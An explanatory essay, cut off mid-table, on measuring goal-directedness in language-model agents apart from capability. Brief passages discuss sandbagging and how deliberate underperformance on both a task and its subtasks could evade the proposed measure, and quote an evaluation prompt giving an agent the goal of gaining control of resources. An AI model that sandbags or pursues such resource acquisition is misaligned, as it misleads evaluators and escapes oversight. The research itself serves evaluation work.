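# Eliciting goal-directed behaviour from language models with minimal scaffolding, and what failures show

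## What is being tested when a language model is given a goal and little else?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on enormous collections of writing and code, and most people know them as chatbots that answer questions. The same model can also work as an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps by acting on a computer, a website or a game and using the result of each action to choose the next. A chatbot becomes an agent mostly through ordinary software around the model. This software, called the scaffold (many researchers say "harness"), passes observations to the model, carries out the actions it proposes and manages its memory.

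Researchers who want to know what a model can do on its own use minimal scaffolding. They write a short general prompt, state a goal and run the model in a simple loop. Success is fairly easy to interpret, but failure is much harder because the model may lack the ability, have it and not use it, or need just one more sentence of instruction to use it.

### The plain loop

A model outputs only text, so another program has to turn the text into deeds. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe the usual arrangement. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the goal and a list of the actions it may take. The model writes some reasoning, if any, and then an action. The scaffold picks the action out of the text, executes it, adds both the action and its outcome to the prompt, and calls the model again. In rough code:

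```
context = instructions + goal
repeat until out of steps:
    reply = model(context)
    action = find_action(reply)
    if action is "finish": stop
    result = run(action)
    context = context + reply + result
```

One of the easiest tasks in their study was to find the password for an email address, stored somewhere on a machine. A run might start with only the instructions and the goal in the context. The model replies that the address is probably in a text file, and ends with a command that searches the home directory for it. The scaffold runs the search, which returns one file name, and appends the reply and the file name to the context. On the second turn, the model receives the instructions, the goal, its earlier reply and the file name, and outputs a command that prints the file. The scaffold runs that command and adds the output, which includes the password, to the context.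 The model's third reply reports the password and ends the run.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The agent has continuity only because the scaffold pastes earlier text back into the model's input. The scaffold can paste only as much as fits in the context window, which is the most text the model can take into account at once.

Even the line of code that finds the action in the model's output matters. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, has a leaderboard for models run in a plain loop, and its maintainers warn that results from two releases of their scaffold are not necessarily comparable. The older release reads actions from the model's prose, while the newer one uses the structured "tool calls" that recent models can produce. Kinniment and colleagues asked an agent to write another language-model agent, and it failed because the code it wrote contained the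 character sequence that its own scaffold treated as the end of a command. This is a nearly pure example of a spurious failure, one that comes from something easily fixed rather than from a lack of ability.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

How a language model responds to a bare goal depends on its training. A base model has had only the first round of training, on predicting text. Given the words "set up a Bitcoin wallet", it may well add a second to-do item, since that is a plausible next line. To make it act, the engineer has to write a document in which an action naturally comes next, for instance by putting a few finished examples before the new task.

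Instruction-tuned models are further trained to follow requests, so they treat a stated goal as something to do. They also bring habits from chat. On one task in the study by Kinniment and colleagues, an agent gave advice instead of solving the problem; on another, an agent narrated the steps without carrying them out. In a run that asked for a phishing email to a student who had agreed to take part, about 6% of the agent's actions were refusals. The overseers replaced each refusal with a sentence in which the model agreed to plan the job, then let it continue, because they wanted to measure what it could do, not what it was inclined to do.

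This extra training may also help. The release version of GPT-4 completed a few more of their tasks than an earlier version with less of it, but the earlier version also had a shorter context window, so the training may not explain the difference.

Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before they answer or act, and often have a setting, called reasoning effort, for how much they write. They do on their own much of what prompts once had to ask for. Researchers can see how much the written working contributes by forbidding it. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that GPT-5.5 without any written reasoning correctly answers half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes.

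Reasoning models can also fit badly into a loop that was designed for something else. For *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (spring 2025) tried some in a simple block-stacking world and found that they frequently made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The researchers left these models out of the systematic tests. Very old models can fit badly too. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, moved its measurements to new infrastructure, it dropped some models partly because they would have needed significant changes to the tool-calling scaffold. It is therefore somewhat unclear what it means to give every model the same set-up.

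### From a single prompt to task-specific advice

A language model may have no scaffold or one that took months to engineer. The table orders scaffolds by how much they add and shows how the work is divided between the person who builds the scaffold and the model.

| Set-up | What it adds | What the engineer supplies | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | One attempt at an answer | The wording | The whole answer |
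| Self-prompting loop | Further steps, with no new facts from outside | The repetition | Its own next instruction |
| Reason-and-act loop with tools | Real results, which can contradict the model | The tools and the code that runs them | The choice and order of actions |
| Managed memory | Work that outlasts the context window | The rule for what stays | Usually the notes themselves |
| Planner and checker roles | Separate calls that divide the work or review it | The division of labour | The plans and verdicts |
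| Task-specific advice | Knowledge about this particular task | The knowledge | Its application |

Minimal scaffolding means a short general prompt and one of the plain loops near the top. It can include a general tool such as a command line, but not a tool built for the specific task.

Many scaffolds stop being minimal in how they handle memory. The simplest agent in the study by Kinniment and colleagues dropped its earliest actions once the context was full (truncation). Other scaffolds replace old material with a summary (compaction) or give the model files to write in. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, a July 2026 paper, describes agents that play unfamiliar puzzle games with two such files: a lasting guide to the game and a scratchpad that the scaffold wipes at the start of each level. The model writes the contents, but an engineer has already decided to keep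 general rules and discard the details of each level, which builds useful knowledge about the game into the scaffold.

Extra roles can cause failures of their own, because the roles have to communicate. One of the more elaborate agents of 2023 could delegate subtasks to fresh copies of the model. In the phishing run, it delegated the background research without mentioning the target's university, and the copy researched a different person with the same name. A single context would still have contained the university. The model wrote a poor message and the scaffold made the message necessary, so both contributed to the failure, and it is hard to say how much each did.

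In the most heavily scaffolded systems, a very large share of the result comes from the engineers' work. Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, review recent projects in which engineers wrote custom code checkers, connected the agent to browser debugging tools, or spent several rounds calibrating the prompt of a separate evaluator. They conclude that the harness, not the model, determines what an agent can perceive and how it acts. They work for a company that plans to sell automated harness building, and their claim is too strong, since different models get very different scores in the same loop. But they are right that a score from such a system measures the model and harness together.

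Even thin scaffolds give the model more than a goal. The prompt of that simplest 2023 agent ran to several paragraphs. It described the model as a capable strategist, writer and programmer, and set an "ultimate goal" above the task itself, which was to "gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". It is unclear whether this helped, hurt or did nothing, but any claim that a model was given only a goal needs checking against the actual prompt.

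### Early history, 2022 to 2023

The models in this history are obsolete, but the designs are still in use. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out made large models much better at multi-step problems. Eight examples were enough for Google's PaLM 540B to set a new record on a set of school mathematics problems. Soon even the examples proved unnecessary, because the instruction "Let's think step by step" could trigger the same kind of reasoning (*A Survey of Large Language Models*, 2023). Neither method changed the model's weights, so the ability must have been there already.

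That October, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined reasoning and acting in one loop. The model could write a thought, which stayed in its context but did not affect the environment, or an action, which returned an observation. They tested this on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as finding a paper and examining it under a lamp. With thoughts, the best of six prompts solved 71% of the games and the worst solved 48%, while the best prompt without thoughts solved 45%.

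On a question-answering test with a small Wikipedia search tool, the loop scored slightly lower than reasoning without a tool (27.4% against 29.4%). Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures and attributed 47% of them to faulty reasoning. This category included a pattern specific to the loop, in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

Each prompt in the household test also contained two complete solutions, written by people, to chores of the same type, so the result doesn't cleanly show what a loop adds. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains to the close resemblance between those examples and the test games, not to the interleaving of thought and action. Small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, were enough to disrupt performance. If the paper is right, the loop was simple but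 the prompt gave the model substantial help, and some of the credit moves from the table's reason-and-act row to its last row.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and a brief craze for self-prompting programs followed. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small software company, published Auto-GPT on 30 March. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist who did not consider himself a developer, built BabyAGI at about the same time. BabyAGI sent the first item on a task list to the model, stored the answer, asked the model for new tasks based on that answer, asked it to reprioritise the list, and repeated the process. According to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023), Nakajima's original version did not execute its own answers. It was almost purely a self-prompting loop, planning and replanning with no contact with the outside world until other developers connected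 it to tools.

ARC Evals, now METR, ran the first careful tests of autonomy, which Kinniment and colleagues report. It built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks, from the password search to fine-tuning a language model on a rented server. The best agent completed four. One agent got stuck in a repetitive loop in more than half of the tasks it failed. The researchers judged the agents far from able to survive and spread on their own, but added that the results put no upper bound on the risk from the underlying models, since better scaffolding or further training might bring out more ability.

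Claude Opus 5 resolved 97% of 500 real software issues in a plain loop with a command line as its only tool, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard of September 2026. The weakest model in the same loop resolved 7.8%. Software has automatic tests, but models still lag where success takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found no useful evaluations among those that AI models designed for them.

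### One failure, three descriptions

One of the twelve tasks in 2023 was to call a given phone number and say a given phrase. The agent had an account with Twilio, a service that lets programs make phone calls, but it had to find the credentials and work out how to use the service. Two of the four agents made the call. Another guessed once where the credentials were and then stopped looking.

The simplest description of the failure is that this agent lacked a capability. A capability is something a model can do under some reasonable set-up, whether or not it does it in a given test. The agent probably could find credentials on a machine, because it had completed the password search. It may have been unable to operate Twilio, but it never got far enough to test that.

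Another possibility is that the agent was able to search but made no attempt to. This would be a shortfall in goal-directedness, which Everitt and colleagues define as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". By this definition, a weak agent that does everything it can scores higher than a strong one that gives up after a single guess.

The remaining description is that the test was at fault. Elicitation is any change to the prompt, tools, sampling, scaffold or training meant to bring out a capability. Here the agents had one run per task, with sampling set to make the model's output as repeatable as possible. They might have succeeded if the prompt had said that the credentials were on the machine, or if they had been given a few more attempts with some randomness. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measures and what the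 same model would reach with better elicitation. METR later wrote guidelines for closing this gap by correcting easily fixed failures during testing, and warned that an evaluator who excuses too many failures as spurious will overestimate the model.

These descriptions overlap more than one would expect from their definitions. If adding "do not give up" had produced the call, it would be true at once that the model had the capability, that its goal-directedness was low under the original prompt, and that this prompt under-elicited the capability. Researchers also disagree about whether persistence is an ability or a part of goal-directedness. Kinniment and colleagues list noticing that a strategy has failed, and switching to another, among the abilities an autonomous system needs, while Everitt and colleagues count trying again after a setback as a sign of goal-directedness. The agent that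 stopped after one guess did neither, and we can't tell from its transcript which kind of failure this was.

Repeated failures of the same kind would not show that a model lacks goal-directedness either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a model that fails consistently may be at the limit of its capabilities. Testing the parts of the task separately helps. Everitt and colleagues asked models to estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements, first as the only task and then as one step in building a tower. Most models did this reasonably well alone and much worse within the larger task. A poor choice of tower by one of those models is therefore weak evidence that it cannot measure blocks.

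## How can goal-directedness be measured apart from capability?

A model that measures a block carefully when that is its whole job, and carelessly when it is building a tower, has an ability that it does not fully use. Everitt and colleagues turn this difference into a number. They compare what a model achieves on a task with what it would achieve if it used all the relevant ability it has, and they take random behaviour as the zero point:

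```
                      actual result - random result
goal-directedness = ---------------------------------
                     full-use result - random result
```

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, with heights averaged over many runs. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm. A model would reach 18 cm if it fully used its ability to measure the blocks, but it reaches only 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.5. A weaker model that also reaches 16.5 cm scores 1 if its poor measuring would limit it to that height even at full effort. A score below 0 means the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its ability.

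Nobody can observe the full-use result, so the researchers have to estimate it, and most of the method is about how they do that.

### Estimating what full use would look like

The test uses a text version of a blocks world, with close to minimal scaffolding. Blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model is told in the prompt that readings are noisy and that repeating them helps. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm for one reading and 0.4 cm for the average of four.

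The two-block tower task requires estimating block heights, so Everitt and colleagues test that ability separately. They ask the model for the height of a single block, allow it unlimited readings, and record the error in its answer. They then use a Monte Carlo simulation to repeat the choice of blocks many times and average the results. In each round, they take the true block heights from an actual run, add to each an error drawn from the model's recorded errors, pick the two blocks that now appear tallest, and record the pair's true combined height.

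For example, if the blocks are 9.4, 8.8, 8.3 and 6.0 cm high and the errors drawn are −0.7, +0.1, +0.9 and −0.2, the estimates are 8.7, 8.9, 9.2 and 5.8 cm. The simulated model picks the second and third blocks and gets a tower of 17.1 cm, although 18.2 cm was possible. The full-use result is the average of 10,000 such rounds. Because it already allows for the model's measurement errors, a model can score 1 without building the tallest possible towers.

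The study has four main tasks, each with its own subtasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | What the researchers test separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of stated heights into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Thinking of divisions, calculating their heights, picking the best |
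| Plan and Execute | Find a good division and build it, despite random disruptions | The Cognitive Effort subtasks, and building a specified pair of towers |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of these subtasks |

The disruptions are fairly severe. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

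The simulations for the later tasks chain more abilities. For Cognitive Effort, the researchers first count how many different divisions the model can generate by repeatedly asking it for another. The simulation then draws that many divisions at random, adds the model's typical calculation errors to their heights, and picks the one that appears best, allowing for the model's mistakes in choosing. A model that can generate only three divisions therefore isn't penalised for missing a fourth.

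Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, among them Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. The researchers dropped runs that a model had not finished within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. Such runs were rare for the larger models and occasional for the smaller ones. Dropping them may make the smaller models' results look better than they should, since an agent that never finishes has failed in some way.

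### Models measured less when they had more to do

No model appeared to make full use of its abilities on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the shortfalls for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they could be due to chance. The models usually fell short because they took too few readings. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro took a single reading of each, wrote that it should probably take several, and then built a suboptimal tower without doing so.

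The number of readings alone can be misleading, though. In another run, with four blocks, the same model took one reading of each, then three more of the two that looked tallest, and built the best possible tower. It had little reason to measure the clearly short blocks more precisely. The formula avoids this problem because it uses the height of the tower, not the number of readings.

The Plan and Execute task shows most clearly how goal-directedness scores differ from ordinary performance. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness because they built towers about as well during the task as in the separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than the others on the full task.

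A simpler explanation for the shortfall is that models get worse as their context fills up, and a larger task produces more text. To test this, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the subtasks in one continuous context, estimating each block in turn and then building. The context was at least as long as in the original task, yet the models generally did better. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception, as it got worse in long contexts on the Combined task. So context length doesn't explain most of the shortfall, at least for this family of models. But this setup also gave the models each next step, so it can't rule out that they fell short on the original task because they were bad at organising the work.

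The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and on two simpler measures. The first measure was whether a model rebuilds a tower of 15 blocks that collapses at a height fixed in advance, though the Gemini models did not fit the pattern here. The second was how many readings a model takes when its only task is to estimate a height and each extra reading is worth less than the last. Everitt and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. That may be right, but eight models tested in one blocks world are weak evidence for it, and some of the agreement arises because the main tasks share subtasks.

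Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers on Information Gathering, mostly when there were five blocks, but they still fell well short of the simulated full-use result. Telling the model that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse.

### What has happened since early 2025

These models are now far out of date, and there seems to be no published rerun on current ones, though a rerun with the same tasks might not reveal much. *GDM paper*, a short forum post about the study, notes that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already scored over 95% and GPT-4 over 70%, and calls the measure mostly saturated. The 95% figure is a little hard to reconcile with Everitt and colleagues' description of Gemini 2.0 Flash as still far from fully using its capabilities after encouragement, unless the shortfall is concentrated in a few settings. Newer models could easily score close to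 100% on a task with five blocks and still cut corners on one that takes a day.

The closest later evidence comes from *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026), which gave five models about 1,300 small tasks, such as explaining code or planning a holiday, and put short motivating or demotivating statements before them in the prompt. Statements that the task was meaningless or futile reliably reduced the answers' quality, length and apparent effort, as rated by another language model. Motivating statements, such as encouragement or offers of money, had mixed effects, and when they helped, they raised apparent effort more than quality. Threatening a loss of money worked better than promising a gain in four of the five models.

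As in the block results, it was easier to make models do worse than to make them do better. The models were again of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash generation, so the result doesn't show how current models behave. They may also have done worse because they are trained to follow instructions, and a prompt that says there is no point in trying hard is close to an instruction to do less.

### Three assumptions behind the score

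The estimate of full use assumes that the model does its best in the separate subtasks. If it holds back there too, the researchers underestimate its ability and so overestimate its goal-directedness. In one height-estimation run, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged three readings and stopped, with an error of 0.2 cm, though it could have taken thirty. A model that made equally little effort on the subtasks and the full task would still score 1 for goal-directedness.

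Everitt and colleagues assume that a short subtask needs less goal-directedness than a long task, and they argue that their results support this. They say that if the assumption were false, models would look fully goal-directed, or context length would explain the deterioration. Their results suggest that models use less of their ability in larger tasks, but don't show that models use their full ability in small ones. The researchers also use the number of readings in the height-estimation subtask in two conflicting ways. One of their simpler measures counts more readings as more goal-directedness, but in their formula more readings mean smaller errors, which count as more ability and make a high score harder to get.

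*GDM paper* suggests using the measure as a warning sign of sandbagging, but the same weakness limits this use. A model that deliberately underperformed on the whole task but not on its parts would get a suspiciously low score, while one that underperformed on both could look perfectly goal-directed.

A model also has to understand how the parts of a task fit together, or a low score may reflect poor planning rather than weak goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. On three of the four tasks, however, some models needed a nudge in the prompt before they reliably understood that their first division of the blocks might not be the best. That nudge is a form of elicitation, so the scores measure goal-directedness after some help.

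This assumption is doubtful outside the blocks world. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested models on multi-step problems and measured how often they failed the whole problem when they could do every step separately. For Llama 3, this share fell from 72% in the smallest version to 39% in the largest. It was still 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model. It would be odd to attribute all of these failures to a lack of effort. In the block study, the logs make poor planning a less likely explanation, and poor planning can hardly explain the run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it should take more readings but didn't.

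The remaining assumption is about what else the model has learned to do. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, and both work against taking forty readings of a block. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing it to an animal that saves energy while it pursues something else, and hold that it is still worth knowing how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt. That is a reasonable definition, but it affects what a low score means. A model that stops after one reading may be following a trained habit of brevity very consistently. It may also be interpreting the request as most people would mean it, since someone who asks for a tall tower rarely wants to wait for forty measurements. The prompt did specify a "maximally high" tower and unlimited readings. Even so, preferring to finish quickly is a different fault from not caring about the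 tower, and a low score could reflect either.

### Comparing beliefs and actions in the same run

Everitt and colleagues estimate a model's ability from one set of runs and apply the estimate to another. Some researchers avoid this by comparing a model's knowledge with its actions in the same run. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) does so with a task in which the model repeatedly chooses between actions whose rewards are uncertain. Before each choice, the model has to calculate a value for each action by combining the action's average reward so far with a bonus if it has rarely been tried. The researchers measure "knowing" by whether the calculated values are correct and "doing" by whether the model picks the action with the highest value.

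Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, apply the idea to 26 weeks of decisions about restocking a supply chain in which the model never directly sees the causes of its problems. Their main score resembles the goal-directedness formula. A score of zero matches the performance of a simple restocking rule that ignores warning signs, and a score of one matches that of a reference policy that sees exactly what the model sees and draws the statistically correct conclusions. But the top of this scale is the same for every model, so a low score can reflect low ability. To separate ability from goal-directedness, they grade the explanation that the model writes each week and check whether it acts on a correct diagnosis. The two models that scored below zero ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had diagnosed the problem, but their responses cost more than the shortages.

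A model's explanation of its choice may not match what drives that choice, so it would be useful to look at the model's internal state directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, attempts this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published. The agent sees a complete text map of a grid with walls and has to walk to a goal square, one step at a time. A standard search algorithm finds the best moves, so the researchers can check every step against them.

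The agent made an optimal move about 97% of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7) and 79% of the time on the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a quirk of the layout. When a locked door blocked the path, the agent detoured to fetch the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

When the researchers removed the door but left the now-useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because keys lead to progress in games. If so, this shows a trained-in habit competing with the stated goal more clearly than brevity does, because the agent took extra steps for no benefit.

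The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). One probe took a square's coordinates and the activations from just before the model began to reason, and predicted what was on that square. Repeating this for every square gave a rough map of the grid. The map was right for about 70% of squares and placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, but it was poor at showing walls. A simpler, linear probe was right for only 39% in the reported comparison, so the activations contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't extract well.

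They then checked the agent's mistakes against these maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the grid the probe recovered. The researchers conclude that many failures come from a faulty picture of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

I would not put too much weight on the 57.9%, for reasons that the study's own numbers suggest.

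Overall, the agent's moves fitted the recovered maps less well (82.5% optimal) than they fitted the real grids (about 87%), which is odd if the maps show what the agent believed. The researchers attribute this to picking a single most likely square for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares, the fit rose above that of the real grids, but extra candidates also make it easier for any move to count as right. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so even a randomly drawn map would make many mistakes look sensible. In the most maze-like grids, where chance helps less, the maps could account for only 37.4% of mistakes.

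Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once from the model's activations. Its accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% before the model reasoned to 66.5% afterwards. But it got all of the first five moves right more often with activations from before the reasoning, 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell after the reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The model apparently starts with a vague picture of the grid and the route, and its reasoning narrows this down to the next step.

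A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the maps, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, a method called activation patching. The model's moves changed when the researchers patched every layer at once, at the text of the grid or just before the action, but patching a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had found the map had no effect. The maps are therefore correlated with the agent's behaviour, but the study doesn't establish that they cause it.

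Unlike the block test, probing estimates what the model took the situation to be while it was doing the task. Researchers could ask the model where the goal is in a separate test, but it might consider that question more carefully than it considers the grid while moving. Probing requires access to the model's internals and a case simple enough that researchers know what to look for. The grid study left out grids partly hidden by fog because the agent kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did this too, and the researchers could not separate limited capability from weak goal-directedness on those grids.

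Models can also fail to use information they have. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that when models play strategic games, an estimate of the hidden facts can still be read from the layers where they form their action, but they do not use it to choose the best action. They also fail to do this when they have stated the estimate in words. This resembles low goal-directedness as Everitt and colleagues define it, but the cause might be a faulty connection inside the network, which encouragement would not repair.

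### Measures that leave capability in

Older measures mostly did not try to separate goal-directedness from capability. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), in the interim report *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the ability to steer the world towards an outcome. They include both intention and competence, and give competence priority because an incompetent agent is less dangerous. In their simulated business, GPT-3.5 Turbo earned less than GPT-4o, largely because it kept exceeding its budget. A commenter objected that this looked like a general test of capability and asked what it added to existing benchmarks. Their definition makes sense for judging how dangerous an agent is, but it is not much help in explaining why an agent failed.

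In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define an agent as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps to predict what it does. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50/50 guess, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

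A mouse with a blocked nose and a mouse that isn't very hungry could both find the cheese 80% of the time, and both would score 0.19. Everitt, who worked on both papers, objects in the later one that such measures ignore differences in capability. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note this and show how to give such a mouse a negative score instead.

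Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They accept that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory control for capability. Their deeper objection is that a goal can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its score depends on which goal the researcher chooses.

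They are also sceptical of probes, since different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that saw only the weights could not tell which task a network had learned. This result does not transfer easily to the grid study, which read the activations of a single model and looked for the position of a goal the researchers had chosen. The problem of detail does apply to the block-building task, where a model that scores 0.5 for building the tallest possible tower might score 1 for building a fairly tall one quickly.

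## What do models do when they are left to prompt themselves?

Goal-directedness can only be measured against a goal. In a self-prompting loop, where a model's output becomes its next input, the model has to do something on every turn even if nobody has given it a goal. Its choices then show its habits, and a model may fall back on the same habits when it loses track of a real task.

### No goal

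Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three times each, with ten cycles per run. In each cycle the model could reason and use tools, and it received its final message as a private note to itself at the start of the next cycle. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want".

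In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project. In one o3 run, the model started with ant colonies, moved on to a route-finding algorithm with a "negative pheromone" that marks bad paths, and wrote a simulation it had no means of running. In the last cycle, it worked through its code in text and found four bugs. In four other runs, models experimented on themselves. Gemini predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the human operator, but it began that cycle by reading its notes. In the remaining seven runs, models philosophised about their own nature. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs were projects, all the Opus runs were philosophy, and Grok 4 did something different each time.

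The set-up steered the models more than "no task" suggests. The prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that exists in cycles and has to choose what to explore. The scaffold supplied a lasting memory, a template for reflection and planning, and an operator who answered questions. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator said the point was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it, and Gemini then did roughly that. The consistency between runs is also less striking than it looks, because Szeider set the sampling temperature between 0 and 0.2, so a model would tend to start in much the same way each time.

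After the tenth cycle, Szeider swapped in other models and asked each to rate its own inner experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). Grok 4 gave an average of 1.0 when it continued its own histories and 9.3 when it continued those of Claude Sonnet 4. The difference shows that a model's description of itself can depend heavily on the text already in its context, so these ratings are poor evidence about experience.

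Base models do much less when left to prompt themselves. In an informal test, a small Llama 3 base model repeatedly received its own output as input. When it started from an empty prompt or a single word, it mostly repeated itself. When it started from "You are a helpful assistant", it produced language that suggested a role but showed little sign of a purpose. It repeated the sentence many times and later wrote that it would fire its staff. The test had about 20 runs per condition and detected goals by searching for phrases such as "I will" and "next steps", so its results are only suggestive.

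### When the model's own text outweighs the request

A base model may also understand a request but fail to follow it, because the text it has just written makes a different continuation more likely. *Goal-Direction for Simulated Agents*, a forum post, demonstrates this with GPT-2, a base model from 2019. The task was to write out the alphabet but skip a particular letter. GPT-2 got 0 of 24 letters right, because after "A-B-C-" it too strongly favoured continuing the ordinary alphabet.

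The post explains the problem with an imaginary group of 1,000 people who each try to turn $1,000 into $10,000. Five invest carefully and all succeed. The other 995 buy lottery tickets, and 45 of them get lucky. A perfect predictor that has to describe someone who succeeded will describe a lottery winner, since 45 of the 50 successes came that way. Yet lottery tickets are a terrible way to succeed. Bayes' theorem turns the first kind of answer into the second:

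```
                        P(action | success)
P(success | action)  =  -------------------  x  P(success)
                             P(action)
```

For the lottery this gives (0.90 / 0.995) × 0.05, or about 4.5%. For careful investing it gives (0.10 / 0.005) × 0.05, which is 100%. The important step is dividing by how common the action was overall.

The same correction works on a language model's next word, with the request replacing success. The experimenter runs GPT-2 once on the request plus the letters so far, and once on the letters alone. Each run gives every possible next token a logit, the raw score from which the model computes the token's probability. Subtracting the second run's logits from the first's has the same effect as dividing the first run's probabilities by the second's. Suppose the model should skip C after "A-B-". With the letters alone, C might have a probability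 of 99% and D a probability of 0.5%. With the request added, C might have 90% and D 5%. C is still far more likely, but the request made D ten times more likely and C slightly less likely, so the corrected score favours D.

With this method GPT-2 got 8 of 24 letters right. The raw difference favours rare junk tokens, so the experimenter considered only the five tokens that were most likely without the request. Picking at random from those five would get at most about five letters right on average, so eight is a modest result. The correction favoured the right letter over the next letter of the alphabet in 18 of 24 cases, and in 21 when the prompt did not mention the alphabet, which is better evidence. But an irrelevant prompt might also have weakened the alphabet pattern, so testing one would be a useful control.

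The experiment still suggests that a model can carry some information about a request without expressing it in its output. It also points to a general problem with loops, since every turn adds the model's own text to the context that shapes its next turn.

### A goal stated once

Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested this over much longer runs in *Vending-Bench*. They gave each of nine models a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged a daily fee of $2. Each model had to find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the money. Each had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens.

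The loop was basic but gave the model a fair amount of help. The model received the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history and could save information in a scratchpad and two databases. It also had tools built for the business and a second agent that did physical work such as restocking. Whenever it replied without using a tool, the scaffold sent the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools". For comparison, one person did the same task for five hours through a chat interface.

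| | Mean final worth | Worst run | Mean days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

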